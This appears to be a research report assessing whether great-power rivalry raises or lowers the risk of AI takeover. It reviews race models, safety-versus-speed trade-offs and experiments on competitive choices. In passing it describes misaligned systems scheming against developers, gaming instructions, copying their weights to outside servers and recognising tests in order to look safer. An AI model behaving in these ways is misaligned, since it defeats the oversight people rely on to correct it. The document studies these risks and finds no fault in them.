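# Observable indicators of whether rivalry raises or lowers AI takeover risk

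## The question and the ways rivalry could push the risk up or down

States compete over artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect it to bring them military and economic power. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. Many AI researchers fear that systems more capable than people could permanently escape human control. Competition may raise this risk by leading governments to skip safety tests in a hurry, or lower it by making them secure their AI systems more tightly against spies. Nobody has yet shown which kind of effect is larger.

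### Rivalry, takeover and net sign

Rivalry means competition between states, or blocs of states, for power or security, from peacetime racing through crises to open war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) traces it to the lack of any authority above states. Without one, a state cannot count on help, so it relies on its own strength even if it does not want to dominate anyone. This report uses a separate term, commercial competition, for competition between companies for customers and investors.

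An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their developers did not intend, gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse. The more common term, loss of control, is broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" as critical, and takeover covers only the impossible cases. If engineers contain a rogue system after a month of severe damage, that is a loss of control but not a takeover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in loss of control both cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine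 it in pursuit of their own goals. Either can end in takeover if the systems left in charge are misaligned.

The net sign of rivalry is positive if more rivalry, on balance, makes AI takeover more likely, and negative if it makes takeover less likely. One harmful effect does not make the sign positive, since a larger protective effect may outweigh it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that competition in general can push people to accept risks they would rather avoid but does not always reduce safety, and that analysts have to establish its effects in the particular setting.

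### The channels

Four channels lead upward.

- Less testing. Racing leaves less time for alignment research and safety tests, which, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), makes it likelier that developers deploy systems that scheme against them or game their instructions.
- Faster delegation, which means giving an AI system a decision or action that a person previously made or had to approve. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the US national security memorandum of June 2026 as a move from cautious governance first to speed of adoption first, and the more an armed force runs on AI, the more a misaligned system would already have in its hands.
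- Secrecy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing hampers both public debate about the risks and joint research between the rivals. Safety information (knowledge of how AI systems fail and how to test or control them) then stays on the side that found it.
- Reluctance to switch a system off. After an AI incident, an event in which a system causes or nearly causes serious harm or acts outside its authorised task, a shutdown may look like a gift to the enemy. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind.

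Another four lead downward.

- Tighter security. A state that fears theft guards the files that make up a trained model, and the same barriers make it harder for the model to copy itself out. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, include copying weights to external servers among the behaviours that AI systems have already shown.
- Slower access to chips. Export controls can hold back a rival's most capable systems and so leave more time for safety work.
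- Hostile scrutiny. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from a US policy institute, expects China to monitor American AI closely, and points out that a misaligned American superintelligence could disempower both countries. An adversary therefore has a motive to look for faults that the developer would rather overlook.
- Fragmentation. Blocs that refuse each other's hardware, networks and models may end up with systems that no single AI can reach. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) calls a single AI optimiser a single point of failure, though it adds that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing.

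Several of these channels are mixed or uncertain. A laboratory that shuts out spies can easily shut out independent testers too, so the same decision can both lower and raise the risk. Fragmentation may confine a rogue system to one bloc, but it also means that more than one project could go wrong, and Rendall and colleagues worry that the least cautious developer would then determine the outcome for everyone. Rivalry also does not reliably produce protective measures. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia's H200 chips go to China under certain conditions. Some strategists also claim that rivalry can lower the risk because the leading country can use part of its lead to work on safety, but this works only if its leaders choose to do so.

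### Why the outcome itself gives no data

No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can compare how often takeovers occur in tense and calm decades. Evidence from a first takeover would come too late, because people who had irreversibly lost control could not act on it.

The absence of a takeover so far carries almost no information either. If the risk were one in a thousand a year in a calm world and rivalry doubled it, the probability of ten years without a takeover would be about 99 per cent in the calm world and 98 per cent in the rivalrous one.

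Expert judgement does not fill this gap, because opinions on the likelihood of loss of control vary greatly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts the probability at 75 per cent over a full-speed takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from automating AI research to surpassing human experts in all fields. The figure rests on assumptions about the future, because no takeoff has happened yet.

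People can observe only intermediate steps between rivalry and takeover, such as how many weeks a developer spends on tests or what share of targeting decisions an officer still approves. Using these indicators to assess takeover risk requires estimating both how rivalry affects them and how they affect the risk. Researchers can measure the first effect, at least in principle, but have a much weaker basis for estimating the second. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* states that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard, the monthly chance of catastrophe. Even if researchers measured exactly how much rivalry shortens testing, they would therefore still have to use judgement to estimate how much danger that adds.

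### Four tests of an indicator

An indicator is an observation that is more likely if rivalry raises takeover risk on net than if it lowers it, or the reverse. The term comes from intelligence work, where it has a slightly different meaning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a warning method that American analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. They use "indicator" for a behaviour to watch for, such as an AI system deceiving its operators, and "indication" for a documented case of it. Their seven indicators are meant to warn that people are losing control of AI systems, not to show whether rivalry between states is the reason. A deceptive model in a laboratory would look much the same whether relations between the US and China were good or bad.

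Pherson Associates' *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012), a training course for analysts, lists five requirements for an indicator: it should be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. For the present question, these reduce to four. An indicator must bear on takeover, respond to rivalry rather than to some other cause, change early, and be hard to fake. A country's published annual budget for military AI meets none of these four requirements, though it seems a natural candidate.

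Military AI spending is only loosely related to takeover risk. It covers both software that schedules aircraft maintenance and general-purpose agents with access to military networks, so the total could double without giving any dangerous system new powers.

Military spending on AI also responds to things other than rivalry. A confounder is a third factor that moves an indicator and can be mistaken for an effect of rivalry. The obvious one is technical progress, because armed forces would buy more AI as it got better and cheaper even if they had no particular enemy. Lobbying is a less obvious confounder, and it affects regulation as well as budgets. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms strategically use the language of an arms race to resist regulation. If a government drops a testing rule after months of speeches about China, the cause may be fear of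 China or lobbying by companies that never wanted the rule.

Budgets also change late. Legislatures pass them once a year, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's full-speed takeoff takes 18 months, which leaves time for one new budget, or perhaps two. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that uncertainty about superintelligence may not lift until tensions are beyond repair or someone has already built an uncontrollable system, and an indicator that becomes clear only then would be useless.

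Finally, a ministry can make its AI budget look larger by relabelling ordinary software as AI to impress a rival, or smaller by moving real projects into secret accounts. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book that grew out of articles for CIA analysts, illustrates the general problem with the question of whether Iraq would retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives Saddam Hussein's public statement no weight as evidence, since he might promise restraint and then strike, or threaten and do nothing. It gives considerable weight to more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents, because these are more likely if Iraq is preparing something.

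The same chapter gives the idea behind the likelihood ratio. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill but can't tell much about the cause, because many illnesses produce fever. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. A ratio of one means the observation doesn't favor either hypothesis, and the further the ratio is from one, in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

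Even solid evidence about a single channel tends to have a likelihood ratio close to one. Suppose rivalry were proven to cut testing time by a third. Someone who thinks rivalry lowers the risk overall could accept this, because they may have expected shorter testing all along and believe that gains in security and scrutiny make up for it. The finding would separate the two hypotheses only if the cut were too deep for any plausible gains elsewhere to offset, or if the investigator measured those gains too.

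### Why evidence about companies transfers only partly

Much of the available evidence concerns companies, or does not separate them from governments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive dynamics and from governance failure at 14 to 17 per cent under business as usual. Its competition category covers both AI developers and "state-like actors", so the estimate for competition cannot be divided between them.

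The difference matters because a government can enforce laws on competing companies, but no government can do the same to two rival great powers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that drug makers compete fiercely to reach the market but seldom race to the bottom on safety, and attributes this to regulatory approval, liability and buyers who prefer proven medicines. Most AI developers currently face much weaker versions of these restraints, but a government could strengthen them.

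States also have different goals from companies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability multiplied by a coefficient for the strength of the rivalry. Under that formula, a state that pauses for safety while its rival continues becomes less secure every month, even if its own systems are as good as before. A company in the same position may lose sales, but it can survive in second place. The formula probably overstates the contrast because it omits the shared danger of misalignment from the state's concerns.

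Studies of commercial races are cautious about applying their results more widely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms and suggests in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) acknowledges that real races involve many actors, regulation and reputations. It also acknowledges that its players risked harm only to themselves, whereas many real safety failures also harm other people.

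Pressure from a foreign rival can affect testing even without a market. In a January 2026 speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that his department now treats barriers in test and evaluation as "operational risks". In a memo from the same month, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he told commanders that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may have meant the alignment of AI systems or only agreement among the Pentagon's offices. Either way, his stated reason for haste is a military race.

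Evidence from companies applies to states mainly where it concerns haste, since people who fear falling behind may check less, whoever employs them. It is a poor guide to the ways rivalry between states could lower risk. Companies guard their secrets, but they do not impose export controls on each other or direct spy agencies at a competitor's models. Evidence drawn mostly from companies will therefore cover the ways rivalry could raise risk more fully than the ways it could lower it, and may make rivalry look more dangerous on balance than it is.

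### Peacetime, crisis and war

Rivalry may also raise the risk at one stage and lower it at another. In peacetime, racing raises the risk mainly by cutting testing time, but governments still have time to improve security and argue about chips. In a crisis, delegation to AI systems and reluctance to switch them off become more important. Rendall and colleagues expect automated warfare to shorten the time leaders have to make decisions, which would make it harder for anyone to stop and check a system that is behaving oddly.

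The effect of war on takeover risk is the hardest to predict. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a war there could slow the training of new models by cutting off chips, trade and perhaps electricity. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties from the danger of using an existing one. A long war might reduce the first danger but increase the second, as armies came to depend on the systems they already had. Which effect would be larger probably depends on how capable those systems were when the war began.

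## What models of races and conflict predict

Nobody can observe how rivalry changes AI takeover risk, so economists and philosophers have tried to work it out with formal models. A race model reduces a race to a few quantities, such as how much caution slows a developer down, and computes what self-interested players would do. Nearly all the models have companies or unnamed teams as players, and most leave out spies, chip controls and hostile scrutiny. Their broad agreement that racing is dangerous is therefore weak evidence about whether rivalry raises or lowers risk overall. They are more useful for finding when haste adds danger, and a few include cases in which it reduces danger.

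### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that later papers still build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

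How far a team will cut its precautions depends on its enmity, e, which is the model's closest equivalent to rivalry between states. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. If e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is limited by its lead over the second team, Δ. The leader would like to be fully safe, but if it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth s − Δ to the second team, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. The leader can be fully safe only if Δ is at least e. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the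 probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ is no larger than e.

With two teams, maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The average over all possible leads is 83 per cent. Halving the enmity lowers that average to 67 per cent, while increasing the number of teams to five, with enmity back at 1, raises it to 92 per cent.

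These percentages rest on the harsh assumption that full safety sets a team back by twice the whole range of talent between the teams. If talent matters more, with µ = 4, the risk for two bitter enemies falls to 23 per cent. The model also assumes that safety does nothing for a team except slow it down, so more enmity can only reduce safety.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to test a remedy in which each firm promises to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then hurts less, which has an effect like lowering enmity. If the two bitter enemies above pledged half the prize to causes that each regarded as only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, the risk would fall from 83 to 70 per cent. Companies could sign such a contract, but it is hard to see how a government would pledge away half of a military advantage.

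### Why knowing more about an opponent can raise the risk

The oddest result in the model concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues solve it for teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams with µ = 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
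|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 75% | 50% |
| Only its own | 83% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 83% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, because it might be far ahead or hopelessly behind. It therefore has less reason to take the extra risk. When capabilities are public, the team in second place knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win, and the leader has to cut safety to match. Leads are usually small (a third of µ on average for two teams), so the winner is usually reckless.

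This result may not carry over to states, because each team in the model makes a single, irreversible choice. Real developers can speed up or slow down when they see what the other side is doing, which changes the value of information. If the result did carry over, good intelligence about a rival's AI programme would be dangerous.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, allows for such reactions. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety knowledge can handle. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

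Whether the firms race or pace depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which the other firm's progress lowers it. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if the other firm never does. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both racing and pacing are stable, and both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

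The term in this model that most resembles rivalry is β. If the hazard beyond the safe point is constant, a larger β lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged, so mutual restraint becomes possible at lower levels of danger. This happens because two firms that harm each other with every advance gain less from advancing together, and so give up less by slowing down together.

Secrecy undermines pacing because a firm that can hide a new model for some time before deploying it can race unobserved and build a lead before the other firm reacts. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Contrary to the advice of Armstrong and colleagues, the model therefore implies that firms should make their internal capabilities visible, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company.

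*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can stop developing a technology but cannot restart. The danger comes only from developing the technology further, so it ends when both firms have stopped. In one example, the firms split a market, and a parameter sets how strongly each firm's share depends on being ahead. With one set of the paper's values, firms whose shares do not depend on the lead stop after running a 22 per cent risk of disaster. When the parameter rises to one, they continue until the risk has reached 78 per cent.

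Those figures apply when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped. If the news travels too slowly, both firms may never stop, and disaster is then certain. The same happens if the firms have too little trust in each other's rationality, because each fears that the other will race whatever happens. At intermediate levels of trust, speeding up the news can at first do harm. A firm that will soon learn that the other has stopped is tempted to wait for it to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops early. Early stopping becomes stable again only when the news travels faster still.

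Governments are probably closer to the case where news of a rival's actions arrives slowly. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Even so, if a spy agency learns quickly that the other side has slowed down, and its government is willing to slow down in return, rivalry might supply some of the monitoring that makes restraint possible.

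### What a month of delay is worth

Unlike these models, the takeoff model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, includes calendar time. It can therefore address whether going slower makes AI safer, which is the question underlying the whole dispute. In the model, three companies go through a takeoff, and each divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent.

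Gan builds on the earlier distinction between two dangers. State hazard comes from having a system in use and builds up every month, even if nobody trains anything new. Step hazard comes from training a stronger one and builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety knowledge reduces both. If h is the state hazard, k the step hazard per unit of progress, v the speed of progress and S the stock of safety knowledge, then the hazard at any moment is

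(h + k × v) × e^(−S).

In the main scenario, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36.

Slowing down therefore does two opposite things. Developers reach each level of capability with more knowledge, but they also spend more months exposed to systems that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month: the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard of the takeoff. At full speed the extra knowledge is worth 10.8 per cent and the extra exposure costs 2.6 per cent, which leaves about 8.3 per cent before rounding. (These are percentages of hazard, where 1 per cent means 0.01 on the cumulative scale, and not percentage points of probability.)

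A company in a race rejects this bargain unless the month is worth at least 8.3 per cent. Of this, 0.25 percentage points are the ordinary cost of waiting for profits, and another 0.5 arise because the company counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 or so arise because a month's head start improves its odds of winning the commercial prize. Under a common rule that set the same research share for all three companies and maximised their joint value, they would accept any delay worth more than 0.25 per cent a month.

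| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but no prize for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

If every company also had to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety, the probability would fall to 4.1 per cent under the common rule but would still be 53.6 per cent if companies raced. If one company alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, the risk would fall only to 57 per cent. Its competitors would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent.

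All these figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs, which Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose the pace that matches these inputs. The model's own result is the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, and that gap depends on the inputs. If racing carried a 25 per cent risk, the common rule would reduce it to 3.8 per cent, a gap of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model also counts any catastrophic AI failure, so its probabilities would be too high for takeover alone even if the inputs were right.

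Gan also assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the second half of the climb in capability. Because AI speeds up its own development, that half takes only the last three months of the 18. On these numbers, the first 15 months carry a 29 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a world that survives them faces a 65 per cent chance in the remaining three. This matters for anyone hoping to learn from early warnings, because 15 quiet months would be little guide to the risk in the last three.

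### When slowing down adds risk

A month of delay can also have negative value. If safety research produces no useful knowledge, delay only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. In this version of Gan's model, companies would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

A second case does not depend on safety research failing. Suppose all the danger comes from having systems in use and is the same at every level of capability. Safety knowledge then grows with calendar time, so delay cannot make any given month safer and only adds more months of risk. With an invented state hazard of 2 per cent a month and no learning, an 18-month takeoff would carry a 30 per cent risk and a 69-month takeoff a 75 per cent risk. Anything that hurried developers through the takeoff, including rivalry between states, would lower the risk.

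This reversal assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. Gan stops counting danger at that point, reasoning that a superhuman AI still under human control could help align its successors. If the danger continued afterwards, a faster takeoff would bring the most dangerous period forward without shortening the exposure. The argument that haste is safer therefore depends on this assumption as well as on developers learning little by waiting.

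In an intermediate case, a nine-month takeoff, the risk from exposure rises from 2.6 to 6.4 per cent a month because the same total danger is spread over fewer months. The benefit of a month's delay drops to roughly 4.6 per cent, about half as much as before. A war that cut off chips might also make delay less useful, because step hazard would fall while state hazard continued. Whether the delay caused by the war helped would then depend on whether safety research continued.

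Rivalry can also offset part of the benefit of safety research. When Gan raises the productivity of safety research by a quarter, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if companies kept to their original speed. But they respond by racing faster, so it falls only to 66 per cent. At the higher productivity levels Gan tests, the increase in speed cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. Voluntary safety audits, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, have the same problem in the model because they don't limit speed.

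### Open publication and its limits

Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, the pressure to race would disappear without any rule on speed. All the companies would work from a single shared frontier, so none could get ahead. Each company's research would also move the whole frontier, so each would bear the full risk of its own speed. The companies would therefore slow down to the pace the common rule would set.

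Real publication falls well short of this. A delay of a few months gives the publisher a head start, and secret research restores the reason to race. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the published findings too, and this is the main difficulty for states. Publication that reached only one bloc could ease commercial competition inside it, but would not affect the race between blocs unless the other bloc published too. A government that believes it is ahead will see such openness as giving away its lead.

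The result also applies only to findings about capability. Sharing safety information would not change either side's lead. It would make safety research more productive, though faster racing would partly offset that benefit, as described above.

### How many racers, and how rich

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. In Gan's model, each new company brings its own computing power. The risk also rises in the cases he calculates, but if each added company also adds its own hazard, each company may devote less of its computing power to research.

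Their more surprising result is that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the size of the market. The effect on risk reverses at a critical size. When there are few players, more resources may improve safety, because developers then have enough for both safety and speed. Firms still expect to gain from AGI below the critical size, but above it they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

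Chip controls aim to leave a rival with fewer resources. If the result carries over to two states, which is far from certain, such controls could delay the rival's AI but also make it more dangerous, because the rival would cut safety work first. Anyone who counts export controls as a way that rivalry lowers risk would need to check how the restricted side uses its remaining chips.

The models differ on whether one player's restraint leads others to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize and the number of players. With three companies at his main settings, the others don't respond at all. With two players, his condition for slowing down always holds, which is mildly encouraging for a contest between two states. But this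 result assumes that the other side can see the restraint and believes it will last.

### The case against racing

Advocates of racing often describe the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country is better off racing whatever the other does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a version in which a catastrophe would hit everyone, so it lowers a country's payoff equally whether that country comes first or second. The harm cancels out when each country compares the two outcomes, leaving only the fear of coming second. On this account, even leaders who fully understood the danger would keep cutting safety.

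The cancellation works only if the danger is the same whoever wins and however fast they go. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster also ruins both sides, but a firm can make it less likely by slowing down, so a high enough hazard stops the race. Which account fits real governments depends on whether their leaders think their own caution reduces the danger.

Two members of Rendall's team, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, raise a different objection to the prisoner's dilemma argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). A prisoner's dilemma takes the other player's choice as fixed, but they argue that one country's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race. They also argue that the benefits of winning may be smaller than advocates suppose. If they are right, a government should compare a world in which both countries race with one in which perhaps neither does, and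 racing may not be in its own interest.

Rendall and colleagues add that racing exposes a country to three dangers: it may lose the race, it may end up in a war, or both countries may lose control of AI. War is a danger because rapid and uncertain shifts in power make states afraid of being overtaken and quick to strike. They also doubt that the race is as mutual as American officials believe, because China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. If so, American policy could cause China to start racing in earnest.

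Some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the measures protecting a country's nuclear deterrent. Both objections reduce the expected benefit of coming first, which weakens the case for racing and also the fear that makes a race so dangerous.

The argument gives good reasons to think that an all-out race to superintelligence is worse than cooperation, but rivalry need not involve such a race. Two hostile states might guard their laboratories, limit each other's chips and still develop AI at a moderate pace. The argument does not settle whether AI takeover is more or less likely in that world than in a friendly one, so it leaves open whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk on net.

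### Conflicts too uncertain to put numbers on

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) is a qualitative analysis of civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a clash between great powers. These conflicts matter for rivalry because great powers often back opposite sides in them and armies use them to test AI. The paper describes three pathways from such conflicts to loss of control over AI.

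The first pathway is pressure to deploy. A force that is short of time and people may put a misaligned system into command, logistics or intelligence because making it safer would take too long. This pathway weakens if safety measures cause little delay or loss of performance, or if commanders care more about having reliable weapons than about having them early, since a missile battery that ignores its operators is useless to them.

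In the second, a government worn down by a long war lets AI take over its officials' work, which gives a misaligned system more information, power and freedom to act. The effect could be much smaller, or even reverse, if AI helps officials instead of replacing them and people can still step in.

The third pathway makes problems harder to notice and stop. Leaders who believe early deployment will win the war may commit to systems they cannot easily withdraw. When many AI systems and people interact, it is also hard to see a failure, identify which system caused it and intervene. This pathway depends on leaders believing that military AI is decisive, and better monitoring, some of it by AI, could offset it. All three pathways require the warring parties to have access to highly capable systems.

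Kempkey and colleagues give a formula for the risk that a smaller war grows into a great-power war. They multiply the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that the war escalates and the chance that nobody defuses it. There is historical evidence on each factor, but it needs careful reading. For example, no Cold War proxy war became a direct war between the superpowers, but they attribute this to crisis management that sometimes barely worked, not to low risk.

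They do not multiply any estimates for loss of control, because the links are so speculative that numbers would give "false precision". The likelihoods they assign for war and terrorism measure confidence that a factor will rise, not how far it will rise. This restraint is sensible, but it leaves open whether rivalry raises or lowers takeover risk overall.

### The quantities that decide the sign

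Several of the terms on which the models turn have counterparts that researchers could measure, at least roughly.

| Quantity | Rivalry looks more dangerous if | What an observer could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of safety research | a month of work removes much of the remaining danger | how fast the failure rate of a given system falls while developers work on it |
| Mix of state and step hazard | most danger comes from training new systems | whether AI incidents involve newly trained systems or ones long in use |
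| Response of effort to a rival's progress | developers move computing power from safety to capability | research and safety shares before and after a rival's breakthrough |
| Delay in seeing a rival's progress | months pass before either side notices | time between an internal advance and the other side's first knowledge of it |
| Response to restraint | one side slows down and the other does not | what a rival does after a verified pause |
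| Effect of scarcity | a side short of chips saves on safety first | safety share of computing power before and after export controls |

The first two matter most because they determine whether delay helps at all, while the others only affect how much delay there is or how much care developers take. The first two are also hard to measure. A failure rate can fall because a system has become safer or because it has learned to recognise tests, and minor incidents may have different causes than a takeover would. Researchers can study the response to a rival's progress without waiting for real events, by putting people and AI systems into artificial races and observing what they do.

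## Experiments on choices made under competition and in simulated crises

An experiment can change one condition, such as the presence of a rival, and hold the rest constant, which helps to rule out confounders. Few experiments on AI test rivalry this way. Most give every participant the same kind of opponent and vary something else, such as the size of the risk or the time available. They also mainly study haste, delegation and crises, and rarely security, chips or scrutiny, so they can provide more evidence about how rivalry might raise takeover risk than about how it might lower it.

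### A race between pairs of players

The most direct test of haste is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. Their main analysis covers 338 people recruited online. Each participant represented a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, both chose simultaneously between a Safe move, which took them one step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. After the fifth round and each later one, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so participants could not plan around a known final round.

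Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. The risk was the share of their moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had played Unsafe half the time ran a 30 per cent risk.

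The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They expected fewer Unsafe moves when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 per cent. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

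The payoffs may partly explain why the maximum mattered so little. If two players make only Safe moves for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins outright. Even in the 90 per cent group, that move carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and the player's expected earnings rise to about 99 points.

After their predictions failed, the researchers ran exploratory analyses. These found that the odds of a player switching from Safe to Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after a rival played Unsafe as after a rival played Safe. For a player who would otherwise switch half the time, that means switching about 65 per cent of the time. Simpler versions of the analysis give a ratio of about 2.3. But the model the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more prone to playing Unsafe throughout, gives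 a ratio of only about 1.3, which narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). The researchers warn against reading these associations as cause and effect.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, each step a player is ahead lowers their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players have just played Safe. This effect is no longer statistically significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move of the game. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and leaders are slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

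The experiment is relevant to whether racing cuts testing short, but it can't show how much rivalry contributes. Every player had one opponent and the same prize for winning, so there was no comparison group that developed the technology alone or with a friendly partner. The players were also very different from governments. They were individuals playing for a few pounds, 44 per cent of them were South African, and the instructions described them as companies. The tendency to answer one risky move with another might well carry over to officials, who also watch what the other side does. There is no similar reason to expect the ratio of 1.8 to carry over, because it depends on this game's payoffs.

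### What changes when everyone bears the danger

In this game, a reckless player endangers only their own earnings, and a player who loses the race faces no setback. An AI takeover would harm both sides whoever won, which creates some incentives to take more risk and others to take less.

When harm is shared, whoever takes a risk bears only part of it and so has less personal reason to be careful. Caution also achieves less when the other side is reckless. Suppose a rival's haste already creates a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and your own haste would add an independent 20 per cent risk. Your haste would then lower your chance of survival from 50 to 40 per cent, a loss of 10 percentage points. If the rival were careful and added no risk, you would lose 20 points.

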